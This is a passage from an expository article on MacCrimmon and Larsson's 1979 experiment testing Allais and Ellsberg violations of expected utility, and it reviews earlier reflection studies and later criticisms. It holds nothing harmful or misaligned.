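# MacCrimmon and Larsson's 1979 study of Allais and Ellsberg violations of expected utility

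## The axioms, the problems of Allais and Ellsberg, and the first tests, 1952 to 1974

In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson published *Utility Theory: Axioms versus "Paradoxes"*, a long chapter in which they compared the main axiom systems behind expected utility theory, reviewed the experiments that seemed to contradict them, and reported a new experiment with 19 subjects. Researchers still cite it for its summary of the early evidence and for introducing the names still used for two families of choice problems, "common consequence" and "common ratio".

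Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice between options with uncertain outcomes. Some people hold it as a descriptive claim about how people choose, and others as a normative claim about how they ought to choose. The dispute that led to the 1979 study began over the normative claim.

### Expected utility and its axioms

In this literature, a lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and their stated probabilities. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person values it. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its outcome's probability. For example, an 80% chance of $4,000 and a 20% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.8 × u(4,000) + 0.2 × u(0). Under the theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

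Utility need not rise in proportion to money. The theory allows that someone who values a second million dollars much less than the first may sensibly take a sure $1 million over a gamble with a larger average payoff. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so the calculations below set u(0) = 0.

The case for the formula rests on axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that anyone whose preferences meet a few general conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Mongin's history of the debate, *The Allais paradox*, uses a version with three conditions. Preferences must rank all the lotteries without cycles, be continuous (roughly, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than the others), and satisfy the independence axiom, which has caused nearly all the difficulties.

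Suppose you prefer lottery A to lottery B. Someone now offers to toss a coin. On tails you get a third lottery, R, whatever you decide; on heads you get A or B, and you have to say now which it will be. Under the independence axiom you should still pick A. In general, for any probability α above 0 and below 1:

A is preferred to B if and only if αA + (1 − α)R is preferred to αB + (1 − α)R.

This condition is appealing because if the coin lands tails, your decision made no difference, and if it lands heads, you face the choice you had already made. Oddly, von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list it in 1947. Other theorists stated it explicitly over the next few years.

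The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to cases without stated probabilities. In his system people choose between acts, and the outcome of an act depends on which event occurs. Under the sure-thing principle, his counterpart to independence, events in which two acts give the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate this principle with four bets on a three-horse race.

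| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If horse C wins, f and g both pay nothing, while f′ and g′ both pay $100. The possibility that C wins is therefore no reason to favour one bet over the other in either pair, so anyone who prefers f to g should prefer f′ to g′.

Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would, and so decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee object that this example fits a different and simpler idea, dominance, under which an option that is better in every event is better overall. The businessman compares only two acts, while the sure-thing principle links four. The objection looks right, and it raises the possibility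 that people readily accepted the principle partly because of an example that actually illustrates dominance.

People often treat independence and the sure-thing principle as the same condition. Independence applies to lotteries with stated probabilities, where the probability of each prize matters but not which ticket or ball wins it. Savage's sure-thing principle applies to acts, where it matters which event brings which outcome, and the events may have no stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains that getting from the sure-thing principle to independence also requires the person to be indifferent between any two acts that yield the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Pawitan and Lee treat the two conditions as equivalent once the probabilities are known. Mongin insists that they are not mathematically equivalent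 and complains that even Savage was careless about the difference in the 1950s. The difference hardly matters for someone who obeys all of Savage's axioms, but it matters in an experiment because a subject may not notice that a table of numbered tickets and a list of percentages describe the same gamble.

### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais devised his problem in 1952, with prizes in francs. In the dollar version that is now usual, the first choice is between A and B:

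- A: $1 million for sure.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The other choice is between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. A makes them rich for certain, while B carries a small risk of winning nothing. They will probably win nothing with either C or D, so they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize five times as large.

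Write u(1) for the utility of $1 million and u(5) for that of $5 million. Someone who prefers A to B, and follows the theory, must have

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1).

Subtract 0.89 u(1) from both sides:

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5).

But to prefer D to C is to have

0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1).

No pair of utilities satisfies both. This is what a violation means here: a set of choices that no assignment of utilities can make consistent with expected utility. Caution about risk does not help. A cautious enough person can choose A and C, and a bolder one B and D, but nobody can choose A and D and fit the formula. (B with C is a violation too, though a much less common one.)

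The same four options look different as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

A and C differ only in the last column, as do B and D. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D. This shared outcome is the common consequence, and under the sure-thing principle it should not affect the choice between A and B or between C and D.

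Attributing the violation to the independence axiom in particular requires a further argument. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. B is then an 11% chance of playing L and an 89% chance of $1 million, and D is an 11% chance of playing L and an 89% chance of nothing. A and C are the same as B and D, respectively, but with a sure $1 million in place of L. By independence, both choices depend only on whether the person prefers $1 million to L. But as Mongin points out, this argument assumes that people treat a lottery whose prize is another lottery as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Someone who chooses A and D might be violating that assumption rather than independence, and the choices alone are not enough to tell which.

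### The common-ratio problem

Allais had a second kind of counter-example. In a simple modern version, people choose first between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. They usually choose the sure $3,000 first and then the 20% chance of $4,000.

By the formula, taking the sure $3,000 means that

u(3,000) > 0.80 u(4,000).

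Here the contradiction comes from multiplying instead of subtracting. A quarter of each side is

0.25 u(3,000) > 0.20 u(4,000),

whereas someone who takes the 20% chance of $4,000 must have

0.20 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000).

The later choice cuts the chances of winning to a quarter of what they were, from 100% and 80% to 25% and 20%. The ratio between the two chances stays the same, which gives the problem its name. In terms of independence, the experimenter has mixed both original options with a 75% chance of nothing. The $3,000 is then no longer certain, and many people seem to have valued the certainty itself.

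### The Ellsberg problem

Nobody in the two problems above has any doubt about the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, published in 1961, returned to an older distinction made by the economist Frank Knight, between risks that numerical probabilities can represent and uncertainties that they cannot. Ellsberg's best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that nobody discloses. A ball comes out at random, and you choose between

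- $100 if it is red, and
- $100 if it is black.

Then you choose between

- $100 if it is red or yellow, and
- $100 if it is black or yellow.

People tend to bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. Each time they take the bet whose chances they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow.

All the bets carry the same prize, so utilities drop out and only the person's own probabilities are left. Write them as P(red), P(black) and P(yellow). To prefer red to black is to have

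P(red) > P(black),

and to prefer black or yellow to red or yellow is to have

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the earlier inequality, so no set of probabilities fits both choices. The problem has the same structure as the horse race above, with red, black and yellow in place of horses A, B and C, so the choices violate the sure-thing principle. The independence axiom does not apply directly because the probabilities of black and yellow are not given. Economists now call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity".

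### Savage revises his choices

At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, Savage presented an early version of his axioms and Allais attacked the whole approach. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) recounts that Allais put his two choices to Savage during a lunch break, and that Savage answered as most people do, which violated one of the fundamental axioms of his own theory.

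Savage described the episode in his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers, but he had since laid the gambles out as numbered tickets, as in the table above. His choices would make no difference if one of the last 89 tickets came up. If one of the first 11 came up, both choices depended on whether he wanted the smaller prize outright or a ten-in-eleven chance at the larger one. He wanted the smaller prize outright, so he kept his preference for A over B and reversed his preference for D over C, writing of the change, "I have corrected an error".

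Pawitan and Lee think Savage reversed the wrong preference. The sure-thing principle links the two choices but does not determine which one should change. If the prize on ticket 1 is removed from option C, D is plainly better, because it pays $5 million instead of $1 million on the same ten tickets. Restoring the prize changes only one ticket in a hundred, and under Savage's continuity axiom, a small enough change to an act does not overturn a preference. On their argument, D should still beat C, and by the same steps B should beat A.

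The argument is suggestive but fails. Savage's continuity axiom guarantees only that some change is small enough, and a 1% chance of $1 million may well be too large. Pawitan and Lee concede that they are following the spirit of the axiom more than its letter. A person whose u(5) is less than 1.1 times u(1) also provides a simple counter-example, choosing A and C while satisfying all of Savage's axioms. Savage reversed the choice he did because of what he found he wanted when he thought about the first 11 tickets alone. Dietrich and colleagues similarly observe that Savage looked at the gambles in another way and found that his preference had changed, rather than arguing from the premise that rationality demands consistency.

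Allais thought instead that a prudent and well-informed person could choose A and D with full understanding, and that the fault lay in the axioms. Later in 1952 he sent a long questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter one to members of his Paris seminar. He kept 101 sets of responses for analysis and published some of the results 27 years later. On his famous problem, 46% of the answers violated the axioms. As Mongin notes, Allais had no rigorous principle for choosing respondents, and the two groups did not answer quite the same questions.

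Savage had made the Allais choices himself, but he regarded them as mistakes, like slips in arithmetic, and not as evidence against his theory. He and Allais disagreed about whether people would stand by such choices after seeing the argument against them. A better survey would not have settled that question, but an experiment can test it.

### Experiments on reflection

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, made the first serious attempt to test the axioms. He designed a separate set of choices for each of five postulates, which were essentially Savage's. His subjects were business executives, and he presented the problems as simplified financial decisions.

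For the Allais problem, the executives first made their two choices. MacCrimmon then gave them two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One answer followed the axiom and came with an argument for it, and the other was the Allais pair, with an argument about the value of certainty. The executives had to state in writing which answer they accepted and why. MacCrimmon repeated the procedure with small variations, then interviewed the executives individually in person to check that they had understood the problem and to discuss the competing arguments. During the interviews, choices moved towards the axiom.

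This result supports Savage to some extent, but Mongin raises two difficulties. MacCrimmon described the gambles by the events that determine the payoffs, rather than by probabilities alone, so he was testing something closer to the sure-thing principle than to independence. He also did not report the most useful figure, which is how many of the executives who changed their choices ended up with choices that matched the reasons they endorsed.

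The interview itself drew a more damaging objection. An interviewer who wants only to make sure that an executive has read the problem correctly might remark that both options pay the same in most cases. The executive, facing an expert on decisions, can easily take this as a hint that he should not have counted the shared outcome. If he then changes his answer, he may have seen a mistake or may be following what he gathers the expert thinks, and the record of his choices would be the same either way.

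The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky responded to this objection in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They dropped the interview and returned to Allais's original figures, stated as plain probabilities. Each of the 29 subjects made the two choices, read an argument against them, and then chose again. Those who had violated the axiom read a case for it in the manner of Savage, and those who had conformed read a case for the Allais choices. Because the two groups read opposing arguments, deference to the experimenter could not push all the subjects in the same direction.

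Violations remained the most common pattern. In the final round, according to Mongin, 17 of the 29 participants chose as Allais had predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same figure (59%) without specifying a round. A sample that small is compatible with a true share from about 40% to 75%, and nobody stood to win or lose money. Still, if violations were slips that people correct as soon as someone points them out, far fewer should have remained at the end.

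Because Slovic and Tversky dropped the interview, they could not check whether their subjects had followed the argument, as MacCrimmon could with his executives. Some of their 17 may have weighed Savage's reasoning and rejected it, and others may not have understood it.

Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order with new subjects, who read the arguments first, rated them on a numerical scale, and then chose. Their ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices clearly favoured expected utility. People who have already chosen may defend their answer, while those who read the arguments first may be more open to the axiom. This could explain why the choices differed from those in the earlier experiment, but not why subjects rated one argument higher and then acted on the other. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments and drew no overall conclusion.

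Herbert Moskowitz, also in 1974, kept the sequence of choice, arguments and second choice but let his student subjects discuss the problem freely among themselves between choices. He kept Allais's probabilities, changed the prizes, and compared several visual layouts of the same gambles. By the final round the students had moved towards expected utility, though a significant proportion kept to the Allais choices. Discussion among equals removes the expert's influence, which answers part of the objection to MacCrimmon. But students may go along with whoever argues most confidently, and the shift alone does not show whether they did so or gained insight.

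All of these experiments were small, with samples that Mongin puts at about 30 to 50 people each. The arguments were also about one particular pair of gambles, so even larger samples would not have shown whether subjects who accepted the case for certainty at $1 million thought certainty should count at other prizes and probabilities, or as a general rule of choice.

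## The 1979 experiment: how often choices broke the axioms

MacCrimmon and Larsson's chapter appeared in *Expected Utility Hypotheses and the Allais Paradox*, the volume in which Allais finally published his 1952 survey. They started with the four axiom systems proposed by von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and the economists Jacob Marschak and Kenneth Arrow, which few people had tried to relate to one another. They matched the main axioms across the systems and noted where the systems treat probability and utility differently.

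A set of choices that conflicts with expected utility does not show which axiom the person has rejected. In his 1978 University of British Columbia thesis, *Studies in utility theory*, Larsson attributed part of this difficulty to how theorists had built their axiom systems. Each system gives conditions that are sufficient for expected utility, but some of them may be stronger than the theory needs. Larsson therefore looked for necessary conditions, which anyone who follows expected utility must satisfy, and used them to work out what the problem choices contradict.

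MacCrimmon and Larsson also take the word "paradox" more seriously than most writers on the subject do. Choosing against an axiom is paradoxical only to the extent that people accept the axiom, so after the subjects had made their choices, MacCrimmon and Larsson had them score rules of choice to find out what they thought of the axioms.

### From single examples to ranges of values

Most earlier experimenters had tested one famous set of numbers or a close variant. Their results could not show whether a slightly different prize would have doubled the violation rate or removed the effect. MacCrimmon and Larsson replaced the numbers in each problem with variables and tried a range of values. Mongin considers theirs the most thorough of the five early experiments on the Allais problem, although it had the fewest subjects.

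In its general form, the common-ratio problem is a choice between

- a chance p of winning x, and
- a chance q of winning y,

followed by a choice between

- a chance αp of winning x, and
- a chance αq of winning y.

Here y is the larger prize, p is the larger probability, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks both probabilities. The example with $3,000 and $4,000 has p = 1, q = 0.8 and α = 1/4. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, paraphrases an early example of Allais's own with much larger prizes. People choose between $1 million for sure and a 98% chance of $3 million, and then between a 5% chance of $1 million and a 4.9% chance of $3 million, so α is 1/20. (Mongin says that Allais's original counter-example had a more complex structure, which nobody has tested as far as he knows.)

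Theorists have since generalized the form of the common-consequence problem that MacCrimmon and Larsson used. The version below follows Machina's *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations* (1985).

| Option | With probability p | With probability 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| A | a sure amount k | the better common consequence |
| B | a gamble L | the better common consequence |
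| C | a sure amount k | the worse common consequence |
| D | a gamble L | the worse common consequence |

The amount k lies between the best and worst outcomes of L. In Allais's version, p is 0.11, k is $1 million, and L is a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. The better common consequence is $1 million and the worse one is nothing. Option A is certain because k and the better common consequence are both $1 million. With other values, option A may not be certain, so an experimenter can remove the certainty while keeping the structure of the problem.

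### Violations near and far from the critical values

MacCrimmon and Larsson found that choices often violated the axioms, but the violation rate could fall drastically as they moved the probabilities and payoffs away from certain critical levels.

This may be because a taste for certainty, or anything else expected utility leaves out, can reverse a choice only when the two options are fairly close in appeal. Suppose the larger prize in the common-ratio problem were $3,100 instead of $4,000. Most people would presumably prefer the better chance of $3,000 in both choices. If it were $40,000, most would presumably choose the larger prize both times. Either pattern is consistent with expected utility.

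Fishburn works through an example that makes this precise, using one of his own alternatives to expected utility. In this theory people compare options in pairs, and the advantage of an outcome a over a smaller outcome b is (a − b)f(b), where f gets smaller as b gets larger. Take a prize x for which f(x) is half of f(0), and let the person choose between a chance α of winning x and a chance αq of winning 2x. The person prefers the smaller prize exactly when

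α > 4 − 2/q.

With q = 0.6, the right-hand side is 2/3. When x is certain, α is 1, and the person takes x over a 60% chance of 2x. When both chances are cut to a quarter of their size, the person takes a 15% chance of 2x over a 25% chance of x, which is the usual common-ratio violation. But if q is below 1/2, the person prefers the smaller prize at every value of α, and if q is above 2/3, the larger prize at every value. An experimenter who tested only q = 0.4 and q = 0.8 would therefore find the person's choices perfectly consistent with expected utility, even though the person does not follow it.

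The drop in violations is therefore weaker support for expected utility than it may seem. The theory predicts choices well over much of the range, but consistent choices far from the critical values are little evidence that people accept independence, because rival theories predict them too. Fishburn also expects the switching point to vary from person to person, so no single pair of gambles would identify everyone who violates the axiom.

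### What the 19 subjects chose

The 19 subjects were students. On the common-ratio problems, according to Mongin, three made choices wholly consistent with expected utility, four made partly consistent choices, and 12 made clearly inconsistent ones. On the common-consequence problems, ten made wholly consistent choices.

Some people followed expected utility on one set of problems but not on the other. Ten satisfied the theory on every common-consequence problem, but only three did so on every common-ratio problem, so at least seven people satisfied it throughout the first set but did not fully satisfy it on the second. Since 12 people were clearly inconsistent on the common-ratio problems, at least three of them must have been wholly consistent on the common-consequence problems.

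Some of the violations may have been careless slips, since a series of problems gives people more chances to make them. Someone who follows the theory but makes a careless choice one time in 20 would get through ten choices without a slip only about 60% of the time. The four partly consistent subjects may have been such people. Slips are a poor explanation for the other 12, because careless choices would follow no pattern, and Mongin treats these subjects as having chosen in a regular way that went against the theory. MacCrimmon and Larsson based their tentative normative conclusions on the regular subjects and set the irregular ones aside.

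The sample is very small. Twelve out of 19 is 63%, but even if the students had been a random sample of some larger population, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Also, no experimenter can pay students prizes as large as those in Allais's problem, so choices at that scale have to be hypothetical, and people may think less carefully about imaginary millions than about money they could take home.

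### How the results compare with earlier rates

MacCrimmon and Larsson also collected the violation rates from earlier common-consequence studies. Most were between 27% and 42%, but Slovic and Tversky's rate was well above that, at 59% (17 out of 29).

These rates are not directly comparable with the 1979 count. Earlier studies typically recorded whether a person violated the theory on one pair of choices, whereas a subject in 1979 had to obey it throughout a whole series to count as wholly consistent. Nine of the 19 subjects (47%) failed to do so on the common-consequence problems. That is somewhat higher than most earlier rates, as one would expect from a harder test.

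The choice of numbers matters at least as much. Also in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported 61% violations on a common-consequence problem, the highest rate in the five early experiments. They had changed both the prizes and the probabilities. Their subjects chose first between 2,400 for sure, in Israeli currency, and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and then between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. The average payoffs of the two options differ by only 9 in each pair, so a small attraction to certainty in the first and to the larger prize in the second is enough to produce a violation. Mongin says they calibrated the values "artfully" and thinks the result less representative than the others. That seems fair, given what MacCrimmon and Larsson found about critical values. Although the 61% rate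 is good evidence that the effect exists, it is a poor guide to how often the effect would appear among gambles not chosen to produce it.

Mongin reports that the common-ratio studies, including the one in the 1979 chapter, found clearly higher violation rates than the common-consequence studies. He cautions that experimenters usually set p = 1 in the common-ratio problem, which makes one option certain and probably raises the number of violations. But Allais's common-consequence problem also includes a certain option, so certainty alone can hardly explain the whole gap.

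### Violations without a certain option

Allais explained the choices in his problem by the special value of certainty, and Kahneman and Tversky gave a similar explanation. This seems incomplete, because MacCrimmon and Larsson found that the violations still occur when a suitable uncertain option replaces the certain one. They also found that the relative size of the prizes matters, not their absolute size. This weakens the suspicion that people break the axioms only because they cannot imagine winning a million dollars.

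Machina cites a clear violation of expected utility from Kahneman and Tversky's data in which neither prize was certain. Given a 90% chance of $3,000 or a 45% chance of $6,000, 86% of their subjects preferred the 90% chance. Given a 0.2% chance of $3,000 or a 0.1% chance of $6,000, 73% preferred the 0.1% chance. The smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one in both choices, so under expected utility a person should choose the same prize both times.

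Machina proposes a broader explanation, which Allais's problem illustrates. Moving from A to B shifts ten percentage points of probability from $1 million to $5 million, and one point from $1 million to nothing. Moving from C to D makes exactly the same shift. Under expected utility, the shift has the same value whatever the starting gamble. People who choose A and D reject the shift when they would otherwise be sure of $1 million and accept it when they would otherwise probably get nothing.

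Machina's hypothesis is that people become more averse to risk as the lottery they start from gets better. Starting from a good lottery, they want a larger added chance of the best prize to make up for a given added chance of the worst. Certainty of a good prize is an extreme case. The hypothesis also covers the common-ratio choices, since shrinking all the chances of winning makes both lotteries worse and people then take more risk. Mongin points out that nobody had defined the certainty effect precisely enough to vary it the way MacCrimmon and Larsson varied their problems. He therefore thinks the evidence does not settle how much of Allais's result comes from certainty and how much from the common consequence. However, some violations occurred without a certain option, so certainty cannot be the full explanation.

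### The Ellsberg problems

MacCrimmon and Larsson also varied Ellsberg's problem by changing the number of red balls in the urn. This changed the known probability of drawing red but left the mixture of the other two colours unknown.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) later used a similar method in *How much ambiguity aversion?*. In their analysis, the share of red balls starts very low and rises. At some share r₁, a person becomes indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and at some share r₂, between betting on "black or yellow" and betting on "red or yellow". The sure-thing principle requires r₁ and r₂ to be equal, because in each comparison yellow gives the same result for either bet and so should not affect the choice. If the person also sees no reason to think black more likely than yellow, both shares will be one third. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will already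 prefer red to black when red is fairly rare, and will still prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" when red is fairly common, so r₁ will be smaller than r₂.

A criterion that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 gives a worked example. Take a person who values each bet by the lowest and highest chances of winning that the known facts allow, with a weight of 3/4 on the lowest and 1/4 on the highest. If the share of red balls is r, the chance of black lies somewhere between 0 and 1 − r. The bet on black is therefore worth (1 − r)/4, and it matches the bet on red when

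r = (1 − r)/4, so r₁ = 1/5.

The chance of winning on "black or yellow" is exactly 1 − r. The chance on "red or yellow" lies between r and 1, which makes that bet worth 3r/4 + 1/4. The two match when

1 − r = 3r/4 + 1/4, so r₂ = 3/7.

In an urn of 90 balls, this person makes Ellsberg's pair of choices whenever the number of red balls is between 19 and 38, a range that includes Ellsberg's own figure of 30. With 10 red balls, the person bets on black and on "black or yellow". With 45, the person bets on red and on "red or yellow". Both of these patterns fit expected utility. The Ellsberg problem therefore has critical values too, and the width of the range between them measures how much the person dislikes ambiguity. A person who looks only at the worst case has the widest range, from no red balls up to half the urn.

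Binmore and colleagues describe the ambiguity aversion that MacCrimmon and Larsson found as substantial. This is less precise than the counts for the Allais problems, and we cannot tell from it whether more of the 19 subjects violated the sure-thing principle on the Ellsberg problems than violated independence on the common-ratio problems.

### Larsson's view of the main failure

In his thesis, Larsson went further, concluding that most people contradict expected utility because it does not distinguish known risks from unknown ones. From the studies he reviewed, he judged the effect large enough to cast doubt on using expected utility at all when the probabilities are unknown. He still considered expected utility far superior as a normative theory to the ad hoc criteria that others had offered for cases where people know only some of the probabilities.

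Larsson's own proposal keeps much of the theory but replaces the probability of an event with a "P-measure", a number that also depends on how ambiguous the event is. He defined ambiguity using the event's inner and outer measures, roughly the lowest and highest probabilities compatible with what is known. In Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, red has an inner and an outer measure of 1/3, so it is not ambiguous. Black has an inner measure of 0 and an outer measure of 2/3. Larsson's axioms require that a P-measure is never negative and never falls when an event expands to include more possibilities. They do not require it to be additive, so the values for black and for yellow need not add up to the value for "black or yellow".

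Dropping additivity is enough to allow Ellsberg's choices. For illustration, use the weights from the example above.

| Event | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability | Illustrative P-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Red ranks above black, but "black or yellow" ranks above "red or yellow". With ordinary probabilities, adding yellow would raise red and black by the same amount. Here, it raises red by 1/6 and black by 1/2, because the probability of "black or yellow" is known exactly.

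This is a neat solution to Ellsberg's problem, but it does not solve Allais's. Every probability in the common-ratio problem is known, so the inner and outer measures are the same, and a measure that responds only to ambiguity makes no correction. Yet 12 of the 19 subjects in Larsson's experiment with MacCrimmon clearly violated expected utility on those problems. The theory must therefore have some failure besides ignoring the difference between known and unknown probabilities, though that may be its largest, as Larsson thought.

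## The 1979 experiment: which rules subjects accepted, and what that says about the norm

A theory may fit how people choose without being a good guide to how they should choose. In the second stage of their experiment, MacCrimmon and Larsson addressed the normative question by asking the same 19 students what they thought of the principles behind the choices.

The students read general rules, mostly worded as instructions, rather than arguments about one pair of gambles. They scored each rule from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Mongin describes the list as extremely well stocked. Some rules restated axioms, including several versions of independence, and others gave weaker conditions that follow from the axioms. The list also included rules of thumb that contradict the axioms, such as preferring certainty in some circumstances.

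The students did not choose again after scoring the rules, so MacCrimmon and Larsson never observed whether they would keep or change choices that broke rules they had just approved. Mongin suggests that the first two stages were already so complex that a third was impractical. MacCrimmon and Larsson still conclude that many careful, intelligent people seem to violate some of the axioms "even upon reflection on their choices". That conclusion rests on the scores alone. A student who broke independence and then gave the independence rule 9 out of 10 might have changed the choice if given the chance, as Savage did.

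### The scores and the choices

On average, the students agreed more with the certainty rule than with the expected utility rules in both the common-ratio and the common-consequence problems. MacCrimmon and Larsson also compared the scores with the students' choices.

| Problems | Choices | Students | Higher average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | Wholly consistent with expected utility | 3 | Expected utility rules, very slightly |
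| Common ratio | Clearly inconsistent | 12 | Certainty rule, clearly |
| Common consequence | Wholly consistent with expected utility | 10 | Certainty rule |

The common-ratio results look orderly, but a very slight difference among three people provides almost no evidence. The 12 violators provide better evidence, because they also favoured a rule that would justify their choices.

The common-consequence results do not fit this picture, and Mongin calls them chaotic. Ten students obeyed the theory on all of these problems, yet on average they scored its rules lower than the certainty rule. This is a little less strange given that most of the ten had not fully satisfied the theory on the common-ratio problems, where their liking for certainty may have affected their choices. Also, the certainty rule and independence do not always conflict. In Allais's problem, someone following the certainty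 rule takes A over B, and independence requires only that a person who takes A also takes C, so a cautious student who chose A and C would have followed both rules. Over a wide range of prizes, though, only an extremely cautious person could keep to both.

MacCrimmon and Larsson report that people often prefer rules that contradict their own choices. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Allais needed people who violate the axioms knowingly and for reasons they accept. Someone who violates independence but prefers the independence rule seems to have made a mistake, as Savage said he had. But defenders of expected utility cannot count everyone who obeys the theory as a supporter. Ten students obeyed it while leaning towards a rival rule, and some may have obeyed it only because many of the gambles were far from the critical values. When a person's choices and scores disagree, we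 have no good reason to treat either as the person's real opinion.

The students scored the rules after making their choices, but a wish to justify those choices probably doesn't fully explain the scores. Some of Slovic and Tversky's subjects rated the arguments before choosing, and they too tended to favour the argument for certainty. The wording of the rules may also matter. A rule about mixing two lotteries with a third is harder to understand than a rule to prefer a sure thing, and people may give lower scores to rules they find obscure.

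### Mongin's criticisms

Mongin is disappointed by how little MacCrimmon and Larsson got out of such a thorough experiment. The average scores were above 5, which suggests to him that the students tended to accept whatever rule they read. If this raised every score equally, the certainty rule would still score higher than independence, but the lower score for independence would not mean that anyone rejected it. The students may have agreed with both rules, and slightly more with the certainty rule.

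Mongin's more serious complaint is that the chapter reports group averages, when the question is about individuals. Suppose, using invented scores, that the 12 common-ratio violators gave the certainty rule an average of 8 and the independence rule an average of 6. All 12 might have scored the rules 8 and 6. Or eight might have scored them 10 and 5, while the other four scored them 4 and 8. The averages are the same, but in the second case a third of the violators preferred the rule they had broken. Mongin says that with only 19 subjects, collecting and using the individual data would have been relatively easy.

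The reliance on group averages matters more than the small sample. Allais needed only one rational person who violates the axioms to refute the claim that every rational person obeys them. A study of 19 people could be large enough to include such a person, but we cannot identify that person from a group average.

Mongin nevertheless thinks that this study and Slovic and Tversky's first experiment support each other. Slovic and Tversky observed people who chose against the theory again after reading an argument for it, and MacCrimmon and Larsson observed people who favoured a rule that conflicts with the theory. His view is reasonable but limited, because nobody had yet shown that the same people did both.

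### A citation for persistence

Later writers have sometimes credited the 1979 study with a result it could not have produced. Malmnäs (1995), in *Allais paradox och maximering av förväntat värde*, cites the study as an example of surveys in which most people prefer A to B and D to C, and keep these choices after learning that they have not maximised expected value.

The experiment supports neither part of this claim. Ten of the 19 students obeyed expected utility on all the common-consequence problems, and none of the 19 had a chance to keep or revise a choice after seeing the rules. The chapter's review of earlier studies also gives the claim little support, since violators were a minority in most of them. Of the earlier experiments on reflection, only Slovic and Tversky's first one fits the claim. In MacCrimmon's and Moskowitz's experiments, choices moved towards expected utility.

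Machina's summary in *Choice Under Uncertainty* (1990) is more favourable to Malmnäs. He writes that none of these three studies found a predominant net swing towards expected utility after subjects had read arguments on both sides. This need not conflict with Mongin's account, since the executives' shift that Mongin describes came in the interviews, after the written arguments. But the absence of a net swing is much weaker than what Malmnäs claims. If 10 people out of 30 violate the axiom before reading the arguments and 10 violate it afterwards, there is no net swing, even though most people satisfy the axiom each time. The totals also don't show whether the same 10 people violated it both times.

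Malmnäs does not actually think that the Allais choices refute expected utility. He points out that someone who will play both of the chosen lotteries is really choosing among four combinations. A together with D, for instance, is a sure $1 million plus a 10% chance of $5 million more. He proves that a person can rank this combination first and still maximise expected utility. The following utilities, with prizes in millions, are one example:

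u(0) = 0, u(1) = 0.90, u(2) = 0.92, u(5) = 0.97, u(6) = 0.98, u(10) = 1.

If the draws are independent, the expected utilities are 0.908 for A with D, 0.906 for B with D, 0.902 for A with C, and 0.901 for B with C. A guarantees the first million, so a person who chooses it can't end up with nothing, which makes the gamble in D much less frightening.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to a different problem. Malmnäs himself notes that Allais originally asked which of two situations a person would prefer, not which two lotteries the person would like to play together. An experimenter can also remove the difficulty by announcing that only one of the two choices, picked at random, will count. The person then has no sure million to fall back on when choosing D, and the contradiction returns. The argument is still a useful warning about instructions, because a student who imagined collecting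 the winnings from every problem in a series could depart from the formula without disagreeing with it.

### Allais's experimental definition of rationality

Even if a better study found people who broke independence, gave it a low score and then broke it again, concluding that a rational person may break it would require a further argument. Allais had one, which Mongin reconstructs from Allais's papers of 1952 and 1953.

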